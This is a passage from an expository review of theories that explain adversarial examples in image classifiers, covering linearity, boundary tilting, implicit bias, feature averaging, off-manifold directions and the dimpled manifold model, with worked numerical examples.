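These budgets are larger than they may look. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range, a clearly visible change. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels practically encode "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't comparable with the 8/255 used in later work. On an ImageNet photograph, however, Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's label with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

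A single step often succeeds, which is evidence that the gradient points in a harmful direction but weaker evidence that the response stays linear along the way. To examine linearity, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 back and forth along the sign direction and plotted a maxout network's ten logits against ε. The logits followed visibly straight segments. The network gave the correct label only in a narrow interval around the real image, and the wrong labels were stable over wide ranges of ε. This is evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' idea that adversarial examples form tiny scattered pockets, although the plot covers only one image and one network.

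If random noise barely changes a dot product, training on noisy images should do little to protect a network against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by training one maxout network on digits with random changes of either +ε or −ε, and another with changes drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The attack still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, respectively, about the same as without the noise.

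### Transfer as a shared direction

Transfer is easier to explain if the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. A perturbation made for one network raises the loss of another to first order whenever it has a positive dot product with the second network's gradient, even if the two don't line up exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained for the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. Different samples of the data give this classifier similar weights, because learning generalises. Different networks should then misclassify the same examples and give them the same wrong labels.

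"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether other classifiers make the same mistakes on adversarial examples that had fooled a maxout network on MNIST. Softmax regression gave the maxout network's wrong label to 54.6% of them, and an RBF network did so for 16.0%. Much of this difference comes from the classifiers' different error rates. On the examples that each classifier and the maxout network both got wrong, softmax regression agreed with the maxout network in 84.6% of cases and the RBF network in 54.3%. Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would give 11% agreement.

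The linear classifier therefore reproduces most of the shared errors. The RBF network's 54.3% is harder to interpret, because some digits resemble each other and this would push any two classifiers towards the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues took the figure as a sign that even this network behaves partly like a linear one, since it agreed with softmax regression almost as often. They acknowledged that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the errors that transfer, and later work attributes transfer to predictive features that networks share.

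Averaging several networks didn't remove the weakness either. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, mislabelled 91.1% of images perturbed against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of images perturbed against only one member. If adversarial examples came from peculiarities of individual networks, averaging in the other eleven should have corrected the errors of the one under attack.

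### The dimension objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the formula ε·m·n gives the shift but omits the natural signal w · x, which is also a sum of n terms. If extra pixels have the same distribution of weights and brightness as the existing ones, the signal also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio of shift to signal stays constant.

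In one experiment, MNIST images of 3s and 7s were enlarged from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 by interpolation, with a little noise added, and a linear support vector machine was trained on each version. Both classifiers had an error of 2.7%. Making them mislabel 99% of the test digits required a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the large images were no easier to attack even though they had fifty times as many pixels.

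Whether the objection holds depends on the signs of the extra pixels' contributions to w · x. Interpolated pixels repeat the signal of their neighbours, so their contributions have the same sign and add up. If the signs were mixed, w · x would grow only like √n, while the worst-case shift would still grow like n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that the worst-case shift also outgrows the output in untrained networks of many standard architectures, where the L1 norm of the gradient grows as the square root of the input dimension d. In the simplest case, the starting weights keep the output at about the same size for any d, so each of the d gradient entries has a size of about 1/√d, and these sizes add up to about √d. By this rule, going from CIFAR-10 to colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels makes an untrained network seven times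 as sensitive to a change of fixed size per pixel.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 by 100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. Moving an image along the gradient to the decision boundary turns its right half grey, and then a person couldn't say which class it belongs to either. So having 10,000 inputs doesn't by itself make a linear classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples.

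The perturbations also differ between linear classifiers and deep networks. Those that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are plainly visible and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like fine-grained noise. The linear account does not predict this difference. Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that a decision boundary can tilt until it lies very close to the data.

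### Steepness rather than linearity

Experiments have found that training networks to be more linear makes them more robust, which is evidence against the idea that linearity as such makes them vulnerable. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes as the input moves, so the networks behaved much more linearly around each image. Networks trained with a direct penalty on curvature instead of adversarial training reached about the same robustness. The method in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) gave the best robustness of its time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and its training ran five times faster than regular adversarial training.

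*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) measures local linearity by the gap between the true loss and its linear prediction:

|L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x)|

Within the budget, the loss can rise by at most ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, plus the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation. A robust network needs both terms to be small. For example, let the input be a single number and ε be 1. A linear loss with slope 0.2 can increase by at most 0.2 because its slope is small. A loss that rises as 2δ² has zero slope at the input, but it increases by 2 at the edge of the budget.

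Linear behaviour is therefore harmful only when the slope is steep. For a classifier with a single score f(x), whose sign gives the label, the L2 distance to the decision boundary is to first order

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

where ‖∇f(x)‖ is the length of the gradient. An adversarial example exists close to x when the gradient is large compared with the score. Theorists have looked for the cause both in the random weights with which networks start and in the way training changes them.

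### Networks with random weights

In a two-layer network with random weights, the usual scaling makes inputs of length √d produce outputs of about size 1. The gradient has d entries of about size 1/√d, so its length is also about 1. By the formula above, a step of about length 1 should flip the sign of the output. This step is about 1/√d of the input's length, or 1.8% for d = 3,072.

Montanari and Wu (2022) proved in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that one step along the gradient flips the sign of a random neural network's output with a probability that approaches 1 as the dimension d grows. The step length may have to grow with d, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly. The proof is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the output. Montanari and Wu addressed this by showing that the network is nearly linear along the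 gradient, without claiming the same for other directions.

Daniely and Shacham proved that small input changes can flip the output of random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and co-authors extended the result to two-layer networks of less than exponential width, and Bartlett and co-authors to deeper ones. Montanari and Wu then removed the limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. Networks can therefore respond steeply to their input before any training. However, an untrained network's labels are meaningless, so flipping one is not an error. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) also point out in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that properties of random networks may not survive training.

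### Why training doesn't find the robust solution

Many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends towards some of them and not others. This tendency is called its implicit bias. For two-layer ReLU networks with the usual losses, earlier work had described it precisely. Once the network labels the training examples correctly, further training turns the weights θ towards a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

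minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here each label yᵢ is +1 or −1. Gradient descent tends toward small weights that still give every example a clear score. The result holds for gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Vardi and colleagues showed with a small example why this preference can harm robustness. Suppose there are d training inputs, one along each axis and all of length √d, half with label +1 and half with label −1. Two networks with one hidden unit per example both fit these data:

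| | Output of hidden unit j | Smallest flipping perturbation, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Network with thresholds | ReLU(2xⱼ · x/d − 1) | at least 15.8 |
| Network without thresholds | ReLU(xⱼ · x/d) | at most 2.8 |

Each unit's output is then added to the score if its example is labelled +1 and subtracted if it is labelled −1. In both networks, unit j outputs 1 for its own example and 0 for all the others. With thresholds, the unit's weighted sum for every other example is −1, so a perturbation shorter than √d/2 can't switch on a second unit. Without thresholds, that sum is exactly 0, and an arbitrarily small perturbation can switch the unit on. Adding 4/d, or 0.004, times each of the 500 examples labelled −1 to an example labelled +1 then makes each of the 500 negative units output 0.004, which lowers the score by 2, from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length 2√2, or about 2.8, in any dimension.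 Yet the network without thresholds has the smaller weights, so the implicit bias favours it.

The general theorem covers every network that meets the first-order conditions, provided that the training inputs are nearly orthogonal. A single perturbation, a multiple of the sum of yᵢxᵢ, then flips the network's prediction on every training example when its sign is reversed for one of the classes. This perturbation depends only on the training set, so it provably transfers between all such networks, whatever their width.

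The theorem also assumes fewer training examples than input dimensions, which rules out most real datasets. In experiments with up to d^1.5 examples (about 31,600 for d = 1,000), a single perturbation much shorter than √d still flipped the predictions for at least 92% of the examples, those with the lowest scores. But the inputs were random points with random labels, so the networks had memorised their data and learned nothing that would generalise.

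Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed this weakness in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* by using clustered data, which has a pattern to learn. They proved that training on such data leads to networks that label new examples well, even when the networks have far more parameters than there are training examples. Small perturbations of new examples still cause these networks to mislabel them, although a network that is robust to these perturbations exists.

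### Averaged features

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, worked out which weights gradient descent finds for such data. Their data have k clusters, whose centres μ₁, …, μₖ are orthogonal vectors of length √d. An input is a centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. They proved that every hidden unit that votes for a class ends up with weights close to a multiple of the average of that class's centres. The network as a whole therefore behaves almost like

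f(x) = ReLU(μ₁ · x + … ) − ReLU(μₖ · x + … )

where the first sum runs over the centres of the positive class and the second over those of the negative class.

Let d be 1,000 and k be 10, with five clusters in each class. At the first centre, μ₁, the first sum is μ₁ · μ₁ = 1,000 and the second is 0, because the other centres are orthogonal to μ₁. If we subtract a tenth of every positive centre from this input and add a tenth of every negative one, each of the five subtractions lowers the first sum by 100 and each of the five additions raises the second by 100. Both sums are then 500, so the input is on the decision boundary. The perturbation consists of ten orthogonal pieces of length √1000/10, or about 3.16, so its total length is 10. In general, the averaged classifier flips at a perturbation length of √(d/k).

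A classifier that picks the nearest centre is more than twice as robust here. Two centres are √(2d), or 44.7, apart, so a perturbation must have a length of at least half that, 22.4, to make an input at one centre equally close to another. The averaged classifier is easier to fool because its output depends on all ten centres at every input. Four of the five subtractions remove patterns that the input did not contain.

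None of this affects accuracy on ordinary data. The noise in this example has a length of about 31.6, three times that of the adversarial perturbation, but it points in a random direction. Its component along the harmful direction has a standard deviation of only 1 and would have to reach 10 to cause an error. Both rules therefore make almost no mistakes on the training distribution, so training does not favour the nearest-centre rule.

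Training with more detailed labels can make a network more robust. Li and colleagues proved that when a network is trained to name the cluster and its outputs are then combined into the two classes, each unit learns one centre and the network tolerates perturbations of order √d. The labels alone don't guarantee this, because some networks name every cluster correctly and still mix the centres. The result also depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent, which in this case leads to the robust network.

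Li and colleagues tested the idea on real images by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and the MNIST digits into odd and even. Networks trained on the original ten labels kept higher accuracy on the two-way task under PGD attack than networks trained on two labels. However, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on ten labels and still have 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, so averaging over merged classes can explain only part of their vulnerability. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks also blend the many local features within a class, such as the parts of an object, into one brittle feature.

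The proof covers two-layer networks with a fixed second layer and very small starting weights. It also requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰ for k clusters. For ten clusters, that is about ten billion, up to a constant factor. Li and colleagues chose these conditions to make the calculation manageable and say they may not be the tightest possible. In a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the averaging still appeared as predicted.

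### Feature compression

In the cluster example, both distances grow like √d, so their ratio depends on the number of clusters but not on the dimension. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, a paper for ICLR 2026, found a problem where the ratio gets worse with dimension. They object to explanations that compare worst-case perturbations with random ones, as the figures of 0.96 and 0.017 do, because an ideal classifier also withstands random perturbations far better than worst-case ones. They argue that the network's worst case should be compared with the ideal classifier's worst case.

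In Gao and colleagues' main example, each input is a sum of d fixed random vectors, each with a plus or a minus sign, and the label is the sign of the last vector. This gives 2^d possible inputs. Changing only the label changes the input by twice the last vector, whose length is about √d, and Gao and colleagues proved that any two inputs with different labels are at least a constant times √d apart. A classifier that finds the nearest possible input and uses its label therefore withstands perturbations of order √d.

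A linear network can use only part of the last vector. To give the same score for every combination of the other d − 1 signs, its score must depend only on the input's component along a direction orthogonal to all the other vectors. There is only one such direction, and the last vector's component along it has a length of about 1 in any dimension. A perturbation of about length 1 therefore reaches the decision boundary, so the network's robustness is about 1/√d of the ideal. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression, because the network bases its decision on a small part of a large difference.

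They trained linear networks with a hidden layer of 3,000 units on a version of this problem with d = 12. Of 50 networks, 20 fitted the training data perfectly, and 18 of these responded to the input along almost exactly the predicted direction. On average, a perturbation 36% as long as the last vector changed the answers of these 18 networks, compared with a predicted 33%. The match is good, but a test at a single small value of d can't show how robustness changes as d grows. The ideal classifier is also a demanding standard, since nobody could search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs one by one for d = 1,000.

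For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues give a more general argument. Let g be the difference between the logits of two classes. On a straight line from an image to the nearest image of the other class, g changes at a rate of ‖∇g‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the line. An attacker who follows the gradient changes g at a rate of ‖∇g‖. If the gradient is about equally large on both paths and cos θ averages 0.1, the attacker needs only a tenth of the distance. For independent random directions in d dimensions, cos θ is about 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. But a trained network's gradient isn't independent of the difference between the classes, so the actual gap between the two distances has to be measured. Gao and colleagues report that their theory also agrees well with experiments on ImageNet networks.

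*An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) had already called fragility an unavoidable consequence of compression, and *Trust but Verify* (2019) illustrated the idea with an MNIST network that reduces 784 pixels to ten outputs. In that broad form, the claim would also make the nearest-centre classifier fragile, because it reduces an input to a single label, yet that classifier is as robust as the distances between the centres allow. Reducing the number of dimensions is harmless if the direction the classifier uses contains most of the difference between the classes. Gao and colleagues' version is more precise because cos θ measures how much of that difference the network uses. However, their proofs mostly concern linear networks and artificial data, and *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), a short abstract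 by the same group, states the claim more cautiously in its title.

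## Directions the training data never constrain

If the training data never vary along some direction in input space, a classifier's response along that direction has no effect on the training loss. Training therefore does not weaken that response, but an attacker can still move an input in that direction. The off-manifold hypothesis attributes adversarial examples to such directions, along which a small perturbation takes an image off the data manifold and into a region without training examples.

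At each point on a manifold, the tangent directions are those in which an input can start to move without leaving the manifold. The normal directions are perpendicular to all of them. A circle has one tangent direction at each point, plus one normal direction if it is drawn on a sheet of paper or two if it hangs in a room. The number of independent normal directions is the codimension, which equals the dimension of the input space minus that of the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues' higher estimate of about 20 dimensions per class gives CIFAR-10 a codimension of about 3,050.

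### Two examples and a free weight

Take two training examples in the plane, (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, and the classifier

sign(x₁ + a·x₂)

The examples differ only in x₁, so x₂ is an unconstrained direction. The scores are 1 and −1 for any a, so every a fits the data perfectly. The gradient of the loss with respect to a is proportional to x₂, which is 0 at both examples, so gradient descent leaves a at its starting value.

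Yet a determines how close the decision boundary is to the examples. The distance is

1/√(1 + a²)

For a = 0, the distance from (1, 0) to the boundary is 1, so the boundary is halfway between the classes. For a = 10, the distance is about 0.1. The nearest boundary point is then about (0.99, −0.10), so almost the whole perturbation lies along x₂, the direction in which the data never vary.

With k unconstrained directions, each with a starting weight of s or −s, the distance becomes 1/√(1 + ks²).

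| Size of starting weights | 10 directions | 100 directions | 3,050 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

A weight too small to do harm in ten unconstrained directions can be harmful when there are 3,050 of them. With starting weights of 0.1 in those 3,050 directions, a perturbation of length 0.18 reaches the decision boundary, although the two examples are 2 apart. Common initialisation schemes use smaller weights when there are more inputs, often around 1/√n for n inputs. For 3,072 inputs, that is 0.018, and reaching the boundary would take a perturbation of length 0.71.

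Weight decay can remove the leftover weights because the loss doesn't depend on them. If it shrinks every weight by 0.01% per step while the loss keeps the weight on x₁ at about 1, leftover weights of 0.1 fall to 0.037 after 10,000 steps, which raises the distance from 0.18 to 0.44. After 50,000 steps, they are below 0.001 and the distance is above 0.99.

Longer training also helps, but slowly. Without weight decay, training on the cross-entropy loss keeps increasing the weight on x₁, which makes the leftover weights matter less. Raising the weight on x₁ from 1 to 10 would increase the distance from 0.18 to 0.88. At a learning rate of 0.1, this takes about 220,000 steps, and the loss is close to zero for most of them.

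The same thing can happen in the first layer of a deep network. The gradient for a first-layer unit's weights is a linear combination of the training inputs. If these inputs all lie in a linear subspace, plain gradient descent leaves the component of the weights perpendicular to that subspace unchanged. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi proved that two-layer ReLU networks trained on such data have adversarial examples. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) proved that a larger gap between the dimension of the input space and that of the data makes two-layer ReLU networks more vulnerable off the manifold without affecting how well they generalise.

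### Boundary tilting

Few directions in real photographs have exactly zero variance, because cameras add noise. Tanay and Griffin analysed linear classifiers on data that vary only slightly in some directions. The decision boundary can turn along such a direction with almost no effect on accuracy, a mechanism they called boundary tilting.

Suppose the data follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a variance of 1 along one direction and 0.000001 along another. A classifier's weight vector turns from 9° away from the first direction to 81° away, towards the second. This changes the labels the classifier assigns to only 0.2% of the data. But for an input one unit from the centre along the first direction, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16. If the variance along the second direction were zero, no labels would change, as in the two-point example.

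Tanay and Griffin found that overfitting can cause this tilt. They reused their images with a noisy left half and a black or white right half, but replaced 5% of them with pure noise. A support vector machine with regularisation, which penalises large weights, mislabelled 2.2% of the training images, and its weight vector was within 3° of the line between the two class means. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every training image, including the pure noise, and its weight vector was 87° from that line. Barely visible, fine-grained perturbations, much like those that fool GoogLeNet, then fooled this linear classifier too.

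On the MNIST 3s and 7s, the angle rose from 4° with the strongest regularisation to 83° with weak regularisation, and test error was lowest in between. As the classifier began to overfit, it put more weight on directions of low variance. It never put weight on directions with no variance, because a direction can help to fit an unusual example only if the data vary along it. The problem is therefore different from the one in the two-point example, where random starting weights remain in directions with no variance.

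Regularisation helped only when it applied to weights on the original pixels. Tanay and Griffin also trained a classifier after PCA whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. Regularisation then no longer penalises the classifier more for relying on low-variance directions. The classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but a perturbation of length about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool it.

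They suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting. But when Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST, adversarial examples made for one network transferred to the other. Overfitting to one half can't explain that transfer, which limits this explanation.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) extended the geometric explanation to curved boundaries in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They credit Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) with arguing geometrically that adversarial examples leave the manifold, and with noting that the existence of these examples depends strongly on the number of off-manifold dimensions.

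According to the model, training has two phases. In the first, usually fast, the decision boundary moves very close to the whole image manifold, because corrections at misclassified examples push it towards the manifold from both sides. In the second, usually slower, the boundary forms shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training example on the correct side.

Networks gain from a steep response across the manifold because it lets the dimples be shallow. Imagine the images on a flat sheet at height z = 0, and a network with the score

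G·(z − h(x))

where x is the position on the sheet, h(x) is the height of the boundary there, and G is the steepness of the response. To give every cat a score of 1 and every dog a score of −1, the boundary must pass 1/G below each cat and 1/G above each dog. With G = 10, the dimples are 0.1 deep, and with G = 100, they are only 0.01 deep. A steeper response makes the labels easier to fit with a nearly flat boundary, but it also puts an adversarial example close to every image.

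The model also explains why a perturbation that changes a classifier's label from "cat" to "dog" doesn't look like a dog. The shortest path to the decision boundary leads off the sheet of natural images, while real dog images lie elsewhere on it.

Shamir and colleagues tracked a CIFAR-10 network during training and measured the average distance from test images to the boundary. The distance fell rapidly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further. This matches the two phases, although the distance was already small at the start. In simulations with two or three input dimensions, they could plot the boundary directly and see both phases.

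They then approximated the image manifold with an autoencoder and split each PGD perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part looked like noise and was almost enough by itself to change the label. The part along the manifold barely changed the logits, but it made visual sense. In a perturbation meant to turn an 8 into a 2, for instance, it darkened segments of the two loops to open them. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) found a similar contrast in feature attributions, which estimate how much each pixel influenced a decision. The components tangent to the manifold looked meaningful, while the perpendicular ones resembled random noise.

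Adversarial perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but this is weak evidence because random noise is mainly perpendicular too, as Shamir and colleagues acknowledge. If the manifold has 20 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional input space, a random perturbation has on average 99.3% of its squared length off the manifold.

One experiment restricted the attack to directions either on or off the manifold. Off-manifold adversarial examples were only slightly further from the original image than unrestricted ones, while on-manifold examples were much further away. But a gradient pointing in a random direction would produce the same pattern, because a typical autoencoder manifold has between a tenth and a hundredth as many dimensions as the input. On-manifold examples would then be about 3 to 10 times further away than unrestricted ones, to first order. The result therefore shows that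 the number of off-manifold directions matters, but it doesn't confirm that training makes the network especially steep in those directions.

Shamir and colleagues also applied the model to an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. In a simplified version, the experimenters perturbed cat images until a first network labelled them as dogs, and did the reverse for dog images. They then trained a second network on the perturbed images, with the cats labelled as dogs and the dogs as cats, and it still classified many unaltered test images correctly.

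On the flat sheet, the first boundary passes ε below the cats and ε above the dogs. The perturbations move the cats down by 2ε and the dogs up by 2ε. The second network must then place its boundary ε above the altered cats, now labeled "dog", and ε below the altered dogs. This boundary is again ε below the original cats and ε above the original dogs, so the second network labels the original images correctly. This explanation works for new images only if the second network forms nearly the same dimples between training images as the first.

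### Slow learning off the manifold

Principal component analysis (PCA) removes low-variance directions by keeping only those along which the data vary most. In practice this doesn't make networks robust, although it should if low-variance directions were the whole cause of adversarial vulnerability. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) starts from this failure. A revised version appeared in 2026 as *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*.

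Haldar and colleagues call directions of high variance "on-manifold" and directions of low variance "off-manifold", even if the low-variance directions contain useful information. Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most cases, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies much less and separates the remaining cases. A robust classifier should use both features, but classifiers learn the beak feature slowly under ordinary training.

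Gradient descent must take small steps to avoid overshooting along high-variance directions, where the loss curves sharply. These small steps make slow progress along low-variance directions, where the loss is flatter. If the loss curves 100 times as sharply for the wing weight as for the beak weight, a step size that corrects the wing weight in one step removes only 1% of the remaining error in the beak weight with each step. Reducing that error to 1% of its starting value takes 458 steps.

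Haldar and colleagues derived convergence rates for logistic regression and for two-layer linear networks. In their model, the data fill two high-dimensional boxes, one for each class. The boxes overlap in the on-manifold directions but not in the off-manifold ones. If the standard deviation is σ∥ on the manifold and σ⊥ off it, the number of steps needed to learn the off-manifold weights grows in proportion to

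(σ∥/σ⊥)²

The number needed for the on-manifold weights doesn't depend on this ratio. When σ⊥ is a hundredth of σ∥, the factor is 10,000.

This slow progress can be hard to see in the loss. If the classes overlap only slightly on the manifold, the on-manifold features quickly make the loss small, and only the slow directions can reduce it further. Haldar and colleagues call this an "illusion of convergence". If the classes don't overlap on the manifold at all, the fast directions are enough for a robust classifier.

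Slow learning of an off-manifold feature matters most when the gap between the classes along it is small compared with the spread of the data but large compared with the perturbation budget. In Haldar and colleagues' formula, the gradient also depends on the class means, so training can learn the feature quickly if the classes are far apart along it. A very small gap gives little protection, because where the classes overlap on the manifold, no classifier can withstand perturbations longer than half the gap.

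Haldar and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to too little use of low-variance directions, while Tanay and Griffin attribute them to too much. Both can be right, because if a direction separates the classes by a real gap, using it can improve robustness, but if it only helps to fit a few unusual training images, using it puts the decision boundary close to all the other images.

If slow learning is the problem, longer training should make a network more robust even without adversarial training. Second-order optimisation should do so faster, because it adapts the step in each direction to the curvature of the loss. Haldar and colleagues tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained convolutional networks for up to 1,000 epochs with Adam, a standard first-order optimiser, and with a version of Adam that included KFAC, an approximate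 second-order method. They ran each setting ten times.

The training loss was near zero after about ten epochs, and test accuracy stayed around 100% on MNIST and 95% on Fashion-MNIST. Robust accuracy under PGD kept rising throughout training, and rose much faster with KFAC. On CIFAR-10, training ran for 4,000 epochs with Adam alone, because only one GPU was available.

| Dataset | Optimiser | L-infinity budget | Robust accuracy under PGD | Earlier figures that Haldar and colleagues cite |
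|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam with KFAC | 0.3 | about 80% | 3.5% with ordinary training |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adam with KFAC | 0.3 | about 40% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 8/255 | about 60% | 0% with ordinary training, 47.04% with adversarial training |

These results would be remarkable for networks that never trained on a perturbed image, but all the figures in the table come from PGD, which may have been too weak an attack. Cross-entropy can keep pushing the logits apart after the training loss approaches zero, and this could cause the vanishing gradients that made PGD fail in Croce and Hein's tests. Running AutoAttack on the same networks would show how much of the gain is real.

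Networks with batch normalisation didn't become more robust with longer training. Batch normalisation, which many modern networks use, rescales each unit's activations using their mean and variance over a batch of examples. Haldar and colleagues explain the result with implicit bias. Ordinary ReLU networks tend towards the largest possible margin, which keeps the boundary away from the closest examples, while batch-normalised networks tend towards equal margins for all examples. Long training therefore doesn't defeat PGD in every network, although gradients may still vanish in the networks without batch normalisation.

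Adversarial training works, on their account, because the perturbed images add variance in the off-manifold directions, so the network learns those directions faster. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) had similarly conjectured that adversarial training stops the decision boundary from tilting along directions of low variance.

### Tests on a known manifold

Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of natural images is, so it is hard to say whether a perturbed photograph has left it. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoids this problem by using generated images. Each is a 60 by 60 picture of a curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. A short list of numbers, the latent variables, determines each image. Changing these numbers always produces another valid image, and a program can calculate its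 correct label.

A 34-layer network trained on 66 million of these images reached 98.75% accuracy on new ones. One kind of attack changed the latent variables and therefore stayed on the manifold. At the most harmful of nine attack sizes, accuracy was still 94.8%. A second kind changed the pixels directly. With an L2 budget of 0.15, at which the change is very hard to see, accuracy fell to 12.86%.

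Of the unaltered images the network misclassified, 53% were very close to the true boundary between the classes, compared with 6% of all images, and many were hard for people too. The latent attack also tended to cause errors on ambiguous images, but the pixel attack worked on almost any image, including those with an obvious crossing.

Adding Gaussian noise to the training images gives the data some variance in every direction. Kindermans and Staats found that this reduced adversarial errors by roughly 90%, about as much as restricting the attack to the manifold did. The remaining errors were again close to the true boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues found that noisy training hardly helped, but their noise was much smaller relative to the attack. In their first noise experiment, the noise was as long as the attack, so its component along the attack direction was typically only about 4%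 of the attack's length. Kindermans and Staats used noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.08 per pixel. At that level, the noise's typical component along any direction is 0.08, about half the length of an attack of length 0.15.

For these images, the experiment strongly supports the off-manifold hypothesis, because the network had learned the task almost perfectly on the manifold but failed very close to it. The hypothesis is harder to support for natural images. Their training sets are far smaller relative to the difficulty of the task, and even the curve task needed a lot of data, since a network trained on about 33,000 images reached only 89.35% accuracy. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) notes that research has also found adversarial examples on the manifold.

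Some defences for natural images rely on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model, which learns to produce images like those in the training set, to move an input back towards the training data before classifying it. If the hypothesis is true and the projection is accurate, this should restore the correct label. Kindermans and Staats report that defences built on the hypothesis have a poor record of success.

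That record doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a generative model is only an estimate of the manifold. It learns from a finite sample and, like the classifier, can make mistakes away from the data, so an attacker can look for inputs that both handle badly. The same concern applies to newer defences that use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The failures do show that a learned model of the data is a poor substitute for knowing the manifold.

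### Why leftover weights don't explain transfer

Shamir and colleagues say the main open problem for their model is explaining why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The two-point example with 3,050 extra directions shows why this is hard to explain. Suppose two networks have the same weight of 1 on x₁ but independent random weights of 0.1 or −0.1 in all the other directions. A perturbation of length 0.36 changes the first network's score from 1 to −1, but it changes the second network's score only from 1 to about 0.94, because the two sets of random weights are nearly uncorrelated.

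The theory of unconstrained directions predicts that adversarial examples will hardly transfer between networks with different starting weights. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes a similar point about computer programs. Code that passes its tests may well have bugs in untested cases, but programs written separately are unlikely to have the same bug. Shamir and colleagues hope that the shape of the image manifold, which is the same for all networks trained on the same kind of images, will help explain transfer. A shared manifold could explain why two networks' decision boundaries are close to the same images, but a perturbation transfers only if both networks also respond to it in the same way.

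Some adversarial examples fool one network but not others. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gave a method for constructing such examples so that they contain no features from which another network could learn the class. Random weights left over from initialization are a plausible cause of examples like these. Adversarial examples that do transfer between networks need a cause that separately trained networks share, such as a feature in the data that predicts the label.

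## Test error and high-dimensional geometry

The off-manifold hypothesis attributes adversarial examples to regions that the training data don't cover. Another explanation attributes them to the mistakes a classifier makes on the training distribution itself. In a high-dimensional space, almost every input can be close to a misclassified one even when mistakes are very rare, so adversarial examples could be ordinary test errors that an attacker finds by searching nearby.

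### Concentration of measure

This explanation relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional distributions, almost every outcome is close to any set of outcomes that isn't vanishingly rare. For example, when 10,000 coins are tossed, at least 5,155 land heads only about once in a thousand times. But a typical outcome has about 5,000 heads, so turning over 155 coins, about 1.6% of them, is enough to reach the rare set. With ten coins, getting all heads is about as rare, but reaching it from a typical outcome of five heads requires turning over half the coins.

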